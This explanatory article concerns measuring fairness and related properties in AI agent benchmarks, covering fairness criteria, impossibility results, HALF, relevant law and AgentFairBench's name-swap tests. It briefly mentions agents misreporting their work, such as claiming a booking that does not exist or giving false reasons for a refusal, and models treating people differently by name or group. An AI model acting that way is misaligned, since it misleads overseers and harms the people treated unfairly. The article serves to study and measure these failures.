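# Measuring fairness, transparency and explainability alongside capability in AI agent benchmarks

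## What agent benchmarks report and what they leave out

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress, and organisations use them to decide what to deploy. People most often quote the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches the required end state. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from SAP Labs, calls task completion the predominant measure of agent performance and finds it used in software repair, web browsing and scientific data analysis.

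An agent can have a high success rate while refusing one group of customers more often than another, or while giving false reasons for what it did. Researchers have proposed measures for these properties, but they are harder to define for a system that takes many steps than for one that answers a question. It also isn't clear that the extra scores would add any information beyond the success rate.

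### A refund task, from instruction to score

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools or acting on an environment. The model itself only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, the tools, any memory, and the loop that runs each tool call and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

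In the same guide's customer-service example, a frustrated customer wants a refund. The designers of the test write a refund policy, fill a database with orders and support tickets, and give the agent tools that read and change the database. Because the customer has to reply to the agent, a second language model plays the customer, as in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline conversations. The agent reads the complaint, calls one tool to verify the customer's identity and another to fetch the policy, issues the refund, sends a confirmation and tells the customer the matter is closed. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and tool output, and the final result.

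Then a grading program checks whether the database now lists the ticket as "resolved" and the refund as "processed". If the database matches the required end state, the run passes. The program doesn't use the agent's closing message because, as Anthropic points out, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the testers repeat each task and average the results. Some also report a stricter figure, the chance that the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts. An agent with a 75% success rate per run will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

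Other benchmarks follow the same pattern but check different end states. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a reported bug in a public code repository and grades its fix by running the repository's tests. WebArena has the agent use websites, and its graders check that an order went through rather than relying on a confirmation page.

Designers can grade more than the end state, as they do in the refund example. One grader searches the trajectory for the identity check and for a refund of no more than 100. Another limits the conversation to ten turns. A language model then uses a short rubric to mark whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had fetched. Together these graders examine fairly thoroughly how the agent treated one customer, but a single run can't show whether a customer with another name and the same broken kettle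 would have got the money. The rubric's item on explanation also rewards only clarity, so an agent can satisfy it while misstating the reason for a refusal.

### Five properties and where each one sits

*Fairness* requires an agent to treat people alike unless a relevant difference between them justifies treating them differently. It applies to individual decisions and to many decisions taken together, such as who got a refund and how much. People disagree about which kind of equality counts, and their definitions can conflict.

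An agent shows *bias* if it systematically treats a group better or worse than the facts of the cases warrant. Bias can affect the steps an agent takes as well as its decision. If an agent asks only customers from one group for a second proof of identity but then refunds everyone, the final database won't show the bias.

*Transparency* is how much outsiders can find out about what the agent is and how it works, including the model it uses, the tools it can access and the tests it went through. It depends mostly on the documentation.

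*Explainability* is the extent to which someone can understand why the agent took a particular action. It is a property of the account of the agent's conduct, whether the agent gives that account or someone reconstructs it from the trajectory. If the agent tells a customer that a purchase fell outside the return period, the customer should be able to understand the reason, and it should be the real one.

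*Safety* means that the agent avoids causing harm and follows the rules set for it, whether or not it finishes the job. It depends mainly on the steps the agent takes. If the agent pays out without verifying identity and the customer turns out to be genuine, the end state is correct, but the agent still broke a rule.

Each of these properties needs its own kind of evidence. Evaluators can find a skipped identity check by reading one trajectory, but they need a large set of comparable cases to detect unfairness. To judge an explanation, they have to compare it with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They can score documentation without running the agent.

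### HELM and the scoring of single answers

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, is a well-known precedent for scoring language models on several properties at once. Each evaluation run combines a scenario (a set of test questions for some use), a model with a way of prompting it, and one or more metrics, so the same questions can produce both an accuracy score and a fairness score. HELM's seven general metrics are accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias and stereotypes, toxicity, and efficiency. They do not include explanation or documentation.

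HELM also ranked models by a single overall measure, mean win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others, averaged over the scenarios. The ranking covered 16 core scenarios and some 65,000 examples, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), which reanalysed the results of 37 models. Two years after HELM, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models through a separate suite, *HELM Safety*, whose five benchmarks cover six kinds of risk, including discrimination.

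Using several metrics on one set of tasks works reasonably well for agents too, but most of the metrics themselves don't carry over, first because they score text. HELM's toxicity and bias metrics, as Mohammadi and colleagues describe them, measure how often a model's writing is offensive or shows undesired bias. An agent could be polite to every customer and still give some of them smaller refunds. Measuring that difference requires checking the database or the tool calls that changed it.

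Unfair treatment can also arise at more than one point in an agent's work. A model that answers a question produces one output for an evaluator to compare across groups, but the refund agent makes a decision at every step, and its early mistakes can compound. The scaffold can also introduce unfairness. If customers in one region get worse service, the cause could be the model or a search tool that returns fewer of their records. Mohammadi and colleagues liken testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

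Run-to-run variation can also look like discrimination. If an agent succeeds at the refund task 75% of the time and its runs are independent, two identical customers will get different outcomes in 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of pairs. An evaluator who changed the customer's name between the two runs and counted the differing outcomes would have to account for these chance differences before finding any effect of the name.

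### How many agent benchmarks report fairness

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) carried out the most direct count so far in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, to find out whether a government body could rely on existing benchmarks when choosing an agent. They derived their requirements from the literature on public administration and automation. The tasks should be realistic, should depend on one another as the stages of real work do, and should come from the public sector or fall under the same constraints. The results should include cost and fairness as well as performance.

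Rystrøm and colleagues searched arXiv and the proceedings of the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences for the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent", and found 1,312 papers after removing duplicates. A language model screened these and kept 640 that introduced a benchmark, of which 518 concerned agents. The percentages below are shares of these 518, though the paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 1,300. The counts are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

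| Metrics in the paper, besides performance | Share of the 518 | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cost nor fairness | 77.6% | 402 |
| Cost only | 20.5% | 106 |
| Fairness only | 1.7% | 9 |
| Both | 0.2% | 1 |

Of the 518 papers, 20.7% report cost and ten (1.9%) report fairness. No benchmark meets all the requirements. The researchers counted 308 as realistic; 94 of those have interdependent stages, and eight of the 94 are specific to the public sector. None of the eight reports both cost and fairness.

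The reliability of the 1.9% figure depends on the labelling. The model answered yes, no or unknown when asked whether a benchmark assesses "bias, disparate impacts, or equitable outcomes across different demographic groups". To check it, the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people per paper, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0% when labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 100% when they agree completely. By convention, anything above 60% is moderate reliability. The human labellers reached 64.4% on cost and 47.8% on fairness, the lowest for any criterion.

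The model agreed with the human labels on fairness much better, at 78.5%, but that figure is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers describe keeping only the items on which both people agreed and revising the model's instructions until its answers matched the experts' closely enough. The human labellers also found fairness metrics in only 8.8% of the sample, or at most five papers, so disagreement over a few papers is enough to lower alpha to 47.8%.

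Part of the disagreement probably comes from the word "fairness". The group had discussed its definitions over three rounds, but the question for the human labellers simply offered "Cost" and "Fairness" as options to tick. The papers that passed also vary in what they measure. Rystrøm and colleagues' example of a benchmark that measures fairness is MAPS, which compares an agent's performance across 11 languages. A gap between languages is a real disparity for the people who speak them, but a language is not quite a demographic group. Another of the ten, ALI-Agent, uses an agent to examine how well language models align with human values, so it evaluates the models rather than the agent. Rystrøm and colleagues state that they checked whether a benchmark has a fairness metric, not whether the metric is appropriate.

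Because the labels are weak, the true figure could well be half or double the published one. Even if it were double, under 4% of agent benchmarks would measure fairness, so the finding that hardly any do would still hold. The preprint appeared in January 2026, and its count doesn't include benchmarks released since then.

Most of the ten papers are about fairness, safety or alignment. The researchers found only two, one by Schmidgall and colleagues and one on court work by Shen and colleagues, that add a fairness metric to a benchmark with another purpose. They consider this the real failing. They argue that future benchmarks should measure fairness whatever their focus, because fairness is a basic value of public administration and often a legal duty, and because unforeseen failures "are the norm, not the exception".

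There is good reason to agree that a separate fairness benchmark isn't enough. An office that wants an agent to process benefit claims will choose it by its results on claims, and a fairness score from a hiring test, perhaps with a different scaffold, is weak evidence of how that agent will treat claimants. But "whatever their focus" goes too far if taken literally. One Terminal-Bench task is to build a Linux kernel from source. It involves no applicants or customers, so a group comparison would have to add them artificially (although a coding agent does have users, and its software may affect other people later). Rystrøm and colleagues hold that the right measure depends on context. In their view, equal performance across groups suits résumé sorting, and a minimum standard for every group suits medical diagnosis. Their rule is most convincing for benchmarks in which the agent decides something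 about people.

### Where surveys of agent evaluation put these properties

Surveys of the field agree on little about what a new benchmark should add. Mohammadi and colleagues sort the targets of evaluation into four groups: behaviour as the user sees it, capabilities such as planning and tool use, reliability, and safety and alignment. Fairness falls under safety and alignment, and their entry on fairness also covers transparency and explainability. The metrics they list for it are awareness coverage, violation rate, transparency, ethics and morality. Judging by their names, none of these metrics compares one group of people with another, so a benchmark could qualify as measuring fairness under this scheme by counting rule violations. "Bias detection" is listed separately under harm, alongside resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent).

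Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, organise the field around what agents can do and where people use them. Their five perspectives are core abilities such as planning, benchmarks for particular applications, evaluation of generalist agents, the dimensions along which benchmarks differ, and tools for developers. In their abstract, they name cost-efficiency, safety and robustness as the critical gaps and don't mention fairness or explanation. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) has four categories for agents, three for kinds of ability and one for safety and risk, which it describes in terms of resilience in adversarial or unsafe scenarios. None of the four clearly covers an agent that quietly gives some customers smaller refunds.

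Surveys of trustworthiness separate the properties more carefully. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) has separate entries for fairness and transparency in its dictionary of metrics. The transparency entry lists the faithfulness, stability and simplicity of explanations. The fairness entry covers fairness under attack and bias in how an agent selects tools, which need not involve demographic groups. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review from September, describes capability benchmarks as much more developed than those for trustworthiness. It notes that the field has no standard metric for whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects what produced its answer. Its table of gaps has rows for safety, alignment, transparency, privacy and governance, but none for fairness.

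Safety has by far the most benchmarks of the five properties. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviews 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and finds that they define safety differently, with some including privacy, truthfulness, bodily harm, policy compliance or fairness. In 61% of them, the designers expect the agent to behave safely without explicit instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks as safety-only, so their results don't show whether the agents that behaved safely also completed their tasks.

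## Choosing a definition of fairness for an agent's decisions

To score an agent's fairness, an evaluator has to decide what should be equal between groups. It could be the share of people the agent accepts, the share of qualified people it accepts, or the share of accepted people who are qualified. An agent can pass one of these tests and badly fail another. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, hardly any agent can pass all three.

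### Harm from decisions and harm from words

A system causes *allocative harm* when it unfairly withholds something of value, such as a job, a loan or medical care. It causes *representational harm* when it describes a group in demeaning or stereotyped terms. Most older fairness tests for language models measure representational harm. BBQ, for example, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes about age, religion, disability and other traits.

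Because agents act, fairness evaluations of them focus more on allocation, meaning what each person receives. A refund agent can be polite and still pay some customers less. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage instead of grading text. Stereotyped text still matters when an agent writes to a customer, but the criteria below cover only decisions.

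### Four criteria and their formulas

D = 1 means the agent accepts a person, Y = 1 means the person is in fact qualified, and G is the person's group. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the agent accepts a person from group A.

*Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires an agent to accept the same percentage of people from each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. An agent could pass by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups differ in the percentage of people who qualify, an agent that never makes a mistake will fail. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the criterion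 as well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify when a court wants to predict who will reoffend.

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues propose instead, compares like with like. The agent must accept qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified people at the same rate too:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

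The rate for y = 1 is the true positive rate, and the rate for y = 0 is the false positive rate. A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, applies only to the qualified. It fits the refund task well, since customers entitled to a refund under the policy should get one at the same rate in every group. The evaluator has to know who is entitled, and a written refund policy can settle that. In hiring, however, an employer never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

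*Equal predictive value*, or predictive parity, starts from the decision and asks how often it was right:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

If the people the agent accepts from group B turn out to be qualified less often than the others it accepts, a manager reading its recommendations has a reason to discount those for group B.

These three criteria use only the decisions, the true outcomes and the groups. Hardt and colleagues show that such figures can be identical in two situations with different causes, one of which most people would consider fair and the other not. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced in a paper of that name, is a criterion about causes. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

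P(D(G←A) = d | X = x, G = A) = P(D(G←B) = d | X = x, G = A)

Here X stands for the observed facts about the person, and D(G←B) for the decision the agent would make if the person's group were B. To calculate D(G←B), an analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations linking group membership, the observed facts and unobserved background factors. The analyst infers the person's background factors from the observed facts, sets the group to B in the equations, and works out what the facts and the decision would have been.

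Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will overcharge them, even without looking at their race. In a simple linear version of the model, the insurer can correct this by including race in the calculation. Deleting names from the files an agent reads therefore doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

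The causal model is the weak point, because people who disagree about why groups differ will write different equations. Benchmarks usually do something simpler and change only the name in a file. Morla and colleagues say that their name swap is not Kusner's counterfactual, since a name is a proxy for group membership and they have no causal model.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment practice has its own version of demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) states it, a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact:

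selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group < 0.8

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates as a ratio rather than a difference, and it allows the lower rate to be up to a fifth below the higher one. A larger gap counts as evidence against a selection method, but an employer can still defend the method by showing that it is related to the job.

### One agent under each criterion

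Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 are qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The agent accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its decisions satisfy equalized odds.

The agent accepts 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 32 from group B, of whom 16 are qualified. The acceptance rates are 50% and 32%, so demographic parity fails. Their ratio is 0.64, which also fails the four-fifths rule. Equal predictive value fails too, because 80% of the people accepted from group A are qualified, but only 50% of those accepted from group B are.

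The table shows what happens to the same applicants if someone alters the agent.

| Agent | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Ratio | Qualified among accepted, A | Qualified among accepted, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 32 | 0.64 | 80% | 50% |
| Accepts only 5% of the unqualified in B | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts 95% of the qualified and 5% of the unqualified in both groups | 50 | 23 | 0.46 | 95% | 83% |
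| Makes no errors | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Original, with ten random acceptances from A withdrawn | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 80% | 50% |

Equalizing predictive value in the second row lowers the four-fifths ratio to 0.40. It also breaks equalized odds, because an unqualified applicant has a 20% chance of being selected in group A and a 5% chance in group B. Making the agent more accurate also lowers the ratio. As its errors disappear, the ratio approaches 20 ÷ 50, the ratio of qualified people in the two groups. A more accurate agent can therefore look less fair under the four-fifths rule, because the ratio depends partly on who applied.

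The ratio is still worth checking because the standard for "qualified" may itself be unfair. For example, it may require experience that employers used to deny to group B, and none of the error-based criteria would detect this. But passing doesn't necessarily mean that group B is better off. In the last row, the agent meets the rule because ten people from group A lost their places, and nobody in group B gained one.

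### The impossibility results

The conflict in the example is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified (its *base rate*), PPV the share of accepted people who are qualified, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the share of qualified people whom the agent rejects. Out of the whole group, the agent accepts p(1 − FNR) who are qualified and (1 − p)FPR who are not. PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

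FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different values of p and the same PPV, they can't also have the same FPR and the same FNR. The only exceptions are agents that never accept an unqualified person or never accept a qualified one. With PPV at 80% and FNR at 20%, the equation gives an FPR of 20% for group A and 5% for group B, as in the second row of the table.

Chouldechova derived this to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica had reported that defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk label if they were black. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for black and white defendants. Both claims were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive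 value had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. *Calibration within groups* means that, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group are positive cases. *Balance for the positive class* means that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* means the same for negative cases. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the available facts allow perfect prediction. This is true however the scores are produced, so the result applies to human judges as well as algorithms. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also cites a proof that, when base rates are unequal, any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration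 conflict.

### Replies to the impossibility results

**Approximate equality.** Few people insist that rates match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and predictive value that would satisfy equal FPR, FNR and PPV at once under different tolerances. On their grid of values, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. At five points, they found many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

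Bell and colleagues then looked for such solutions in five real datasets, including school exams, loans and diabetes screening. They often found them, but a small difference in base rates did not guarantee a solution. In one Ukrainian exam, the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and no list length worked. Their search also used the true outcomes to pick the people on each list, so it proves that a fair selection exists but not that an agent could find it from an application file. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, offer a more practical method, which adjusts a model's outputs to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity as nearly as possible, with little loss of performance in their experiments.

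Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Keeping all three measures within five points can be compatible with this result because that tolerance leaves a fair amount of room. The worked example is a hard case because its base rates differ by 30 points. An agent that accepts 80% of qualified people in both groups could keep all three measures within five points only if about 91% of the people it accepted from group A were qualified, rather than the 80% in the example.

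Accuracy helps more generally. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for a score that is calibrated over the whole population, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them equals a fixed amount:

total unfairness = mean squared error × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

The bracket measures how much more common one group is among positive cases than among negative ones. If a developer reduces one kind of unfairness without changing the error, the other kind must grow. Reducing the error shrinks the total. In the table, the agent with fewer errors has a gap in predictive value of 12 points rather than 30, and equalized odds still holds. Demographic parity is not part of this sum, which is why the four-fifths ratio could get worse at the same time. (The sum also counts opposite unfairnesses as cancelling out,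 so a total of zero doesn't prove that an agent is fair.)

Base rates can also change. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), equal error rates and equal predictive value can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. This could matter for a lender over several years, but a benchmark with a fixed set of applicants can't capture it.

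If the fairness criteria can't all hold, an evaluator can choose the one that addresses the most serious harm in the agent's task. False rejections matter most when the agent hands out help, while false accusations matter most when it flags people for fraud. Some criteria are compatible, however. Bell and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school may want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils and also miss equally few pupils who need help in each group, and it can do both.

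Choosing a definition of fairness is difficult for agents because one model may serve many purposes. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all contexts, because each combination of users and uses has its own requirements. It also argues that a system built from several fair models is not necessarily fair. Both points are further reasons to test the complete agent on the job it will do.

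**Minimum standards.** All the criteria so far compare groups with each other, so a developer can satisfy them by making things worse for the better-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this *levelling down* and argues that it is rarely justifiable in practice. In cancer screening, it would mean missing more cancers in one group to match the failures in another. The paper proposes *minimum rate constraints* instead, such as a lowest acceptable detection rate that the system must reach in every group. Groups can all meet the minimum and still have a large gap between them, so evaluators would do better to report both the gap and the worst-off group's rate.

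Benchmark designers can also avoid the conflict, because they choose the cases. If they give every group the same mix of qualified and unqualified applicants, the base rates are equal, and an agent that satisfies equalized odds will satisfy demographic parity and equal predictive value too. A balanced benchmark like this is good at detecting whether an agent responds to group membership. But the agent in the worked example would have a ratio of 1.0 on the benchmark and 0.64 among its real applicants, so an employer can't use the benchmark ratio to determine whether the agent will pass the four-fifths rule at work.

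### HALF and the severity of harm

A five-point fairness gap matters more in suicide-risk assessment than in film recommendations. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts nine uses of language models into three tiers and weights its score by tier. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health are "severe" and have a weight of 3. Education, recommendation and translation have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. The tiers are based on whether the harm is reversible, how vulnerable the affected people are and how soon they would feel it.

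They tested eight models on 12 datasets, usually by adding demographic details to a case and measuring how the output changed. These were tests of models giving single responses, not of agents. Each dataset produces a fairness score s between 0 and 1, and the overall score is the weighted average:

HALF = 100 × (sum of weight × s) ÷ (sum of weights)

The last column below is a plain average, calculated from the 12 scores that the paper prints for each model.

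| Model | HALF score | Plain average of the same scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| LLaMA 1B | 43.3 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 41.6 | 42.7 |

When the averages are calculated correctly from Mekky and colleagues' scores, weighting by harm only swaps two pairs of adjacent models that were about a point apart or less. They report that it changes the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place, but their "unweighted" column lists GPT-4.1 at 60.3, while the average of its 12 scores is 48.6.

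The finding that fairness varies by use is better supported. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.74 on one mental health dataset and 0.51 on recruitment, and LLaMA 3B ranged from 0.16 on recommendation to 0.87 on education. In the recruitment test, the models received 500 pairs of a résumé and a job advertisement, with and without a phrase giving the candidate's gender and ethnicity. Adding the phrase changed the decision in 9.1% of cases for Claude 4 and 37% for LLaMA 1B, though some of these changes may be run-to-run variation.

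Mekky and colleagues also conclude that good performance does not guarantee fairness. Their legal test, in which models predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, shows why comparing performance with fairness needs care. LLaMA 3B had one of the best fairness scores, 0.78, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.33. But on a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, LLaMA 3B reached only about 15 in every group, while GPT-4.1 averaged between 60 and 67. When accuracy is low in every group, there is little room for a gap between groups, so a minimum standard of accuracy would have been informative here too.

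The scores are also relative. Mekky and colleagues standardise each result against the other models, so 0.5 means average for these eight, not that half the decisions were fair. One of the severe datasets, BiasMedQA, tests whether misleading hints sway a model's diagnosis, which is unrelated to demographic groups. Medicine and mental health have two datasets each, so together they make up 44% of the total, against 11% for recruitment. Mekky and colleagues describe the weights as value judgements that users should adjust. Designers of an agent benchmark could reasonably use the tiers to decide where to test most thoroughly, and deal with the problems of a single combined score later.

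### What the law requires evaluators to measure

**New York City's Local Law 144**, enforced since July 2023, is the most specific of the laws that bear on agents. An employer may not use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, with groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor doesn't have to report error rates or predictive value. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the city sets no pass mark, so the agent in the worked example could stay in use with a published ratio of 0.64.

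At the federal level, the four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on employee selection. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects. The order did not repeal the part of the Civil Rights Act that allows such claims, and private parties can still bring them.

**US credit rules** do not prescribe a fairness formula. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, prohibit lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and require them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Regulation B also generally prevents lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so lenders who want to compare racial groups often have to estimate applicants' race. Regulators have long applied the rules to practices with unjustified unequal effects as well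 as to deliberate discrimination. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop applying them to unequal effects, which would remove much of the legal reason for lenders to calculate gaps between groups.

**The EU AI Act** classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to education or public benefits as high-risk. Their providers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must document how they measured potentially discriminatory impacts. Providers choose the metric and threshold. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027. Anyone planning an evaluation around the EU or US credit rules should check which of these proposals have taken effect and in what form.

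## Testing agents on cases that differ only in a demographic cue

To test whether a name affects hiring decisions, a researcher can invent one job application and submit it under two names. If one name consistently does better, the name must be the reason, because everything else is identical. Economists developed this method to study employers, and researchers now use it on language models. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the name from run-to-run variation.

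### From mailed résumés to matched sets

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent invented résumés to employers who advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports that applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names had to send about 15.

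Twenty years later, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) proposed the same kind of experiment as a standard audit for language models. It used applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and found moderate race and gender disparities. *What's in a Name?* (2024) varied the names in requests for advice, sent mainly to GPT-4, and found that names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice.

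AgentFairBench, the benchmark of hiring, lending and triage decisions introduced earlier, takes its two main metrics from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026). The "agents" in the title are human call-centre workers. Language models graded their calls from transcripts, and the researchers changed details such as the worker's name, religion or past scores. Across 18 models and 3,000 transcripts, changing a detail reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgements.

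AgentFairBench applies this approach to *matched sets*, which are copies of one case that are identical except for a demographic cue.

### How AgentFairBench builds its cases

Morla and colleagues began with 48 profiles: 24 of job applicants, 12 of loan applicants and 12 of emergency patients. Each profile gives 40 to 75 words of information relevant to the decision, such as work experience, debts or vital signs, and leaves out names, pronouns, ages and places. The team intended 20 of the profiles to be borderline, because a name is most likely to change a decision that could go either way.

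They then made six copies of each profile, each with a name that suggests a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. One set might contain Greg Walsh, Emily Walsh, Jamal Washington, Lakisha Washington, Jose Rodriguez and Maria Rodriguez. They used five names for each group so that no result depends on a single name.

Each copy goes to the model in a separate request, so nothing in its input shows that the answers will be compared. For a job applicant, the model decides whether to offer an interview and gives a score from 0 to 100. For a loan, it approves or declines the application and picks one of five interest-rate tiers. For a patient, it decides whether to escalate the case and rates its urgency from 1 to 5.

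The whole exercise runs under five prompting conditions, which differ only in an instruction added to the prompt.

| Condition | What the added instruction asks for |
|---|---|
| Direct | An immediate decision |
| Length control | A decision that uses only the profile and applies the criteria uniformly |
| Step-by-step | Reasoning about qualifications, risks and fit before the decision |
| Simulated panel | An imagined debate between an advocate and a sceptic, ending in a joint decision |
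| Information request | A provisional decision, with the option of asking for one more piece of information |

The length control is about as long as the step-by-step instruction but doesn't ask for reasoning. If both change the results in the same way, the extra text could be the cause.

Finally, Morla and colleagues sent the same copies two or three times to see how much the answers varied when the input did not. They collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model from Meta. They ran Llama on their own machine at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The reported results cover all three domains for Haiku and Llama, but only hiring for Sonnet and Fable. A full run on Haiku costs about $2.20.

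### The metrics and their formulas

A(s, g) is the decision on matched set s with a name from group g, and X(s, g) is the score.

The *pairwise flip rate* is the share of matched sets in which two groups get different decisions:

flip rate(g, h) = number of sets with A(s, g) ≠ A(s, h) ÷ number of sets

Morla and colleagues calculate it against white-male-coded names and also against whichever group the model accepts most often.

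The *six-group score range* is the distance between the highest and lowest of a set's six scores, averaged over the sets:

score range = average over s of [highest X(s, g) − lowest X(s, g)]

They call this range the "mean absolute score difference", a name they took from Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who used it for the average difference between pairs of scores. The two measures can differ widely. Scores of 70, 72, 74, 75, 78 and 80 have a range of 10 but an average pairwise difference of 4.6.

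The *action-rate gap* compares how often the model accepts each group:

action-rate gap(g, h) = share of g's copies accepted − share of h's copies accepted

If changing the name helps group g in five sets and hurts it in five others, all ten flips count toward the flip rate, but the action-rate gap is zero.

The *information-request gap* applies only when the model may ask for more information:

information-request gap = highest group's request rate − lowest group's request rate

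A large gap would mean that the model requires more evidence from some groups before deciding the same case, like the refund agent that requests a second proof of identity only from certain customers.

The composite, called the AFB-Score, combines three of these metrics:

AFB-Score = 1 − (flip rate + score range ÷ width of the score scale + action-rate gap) ÷ 3

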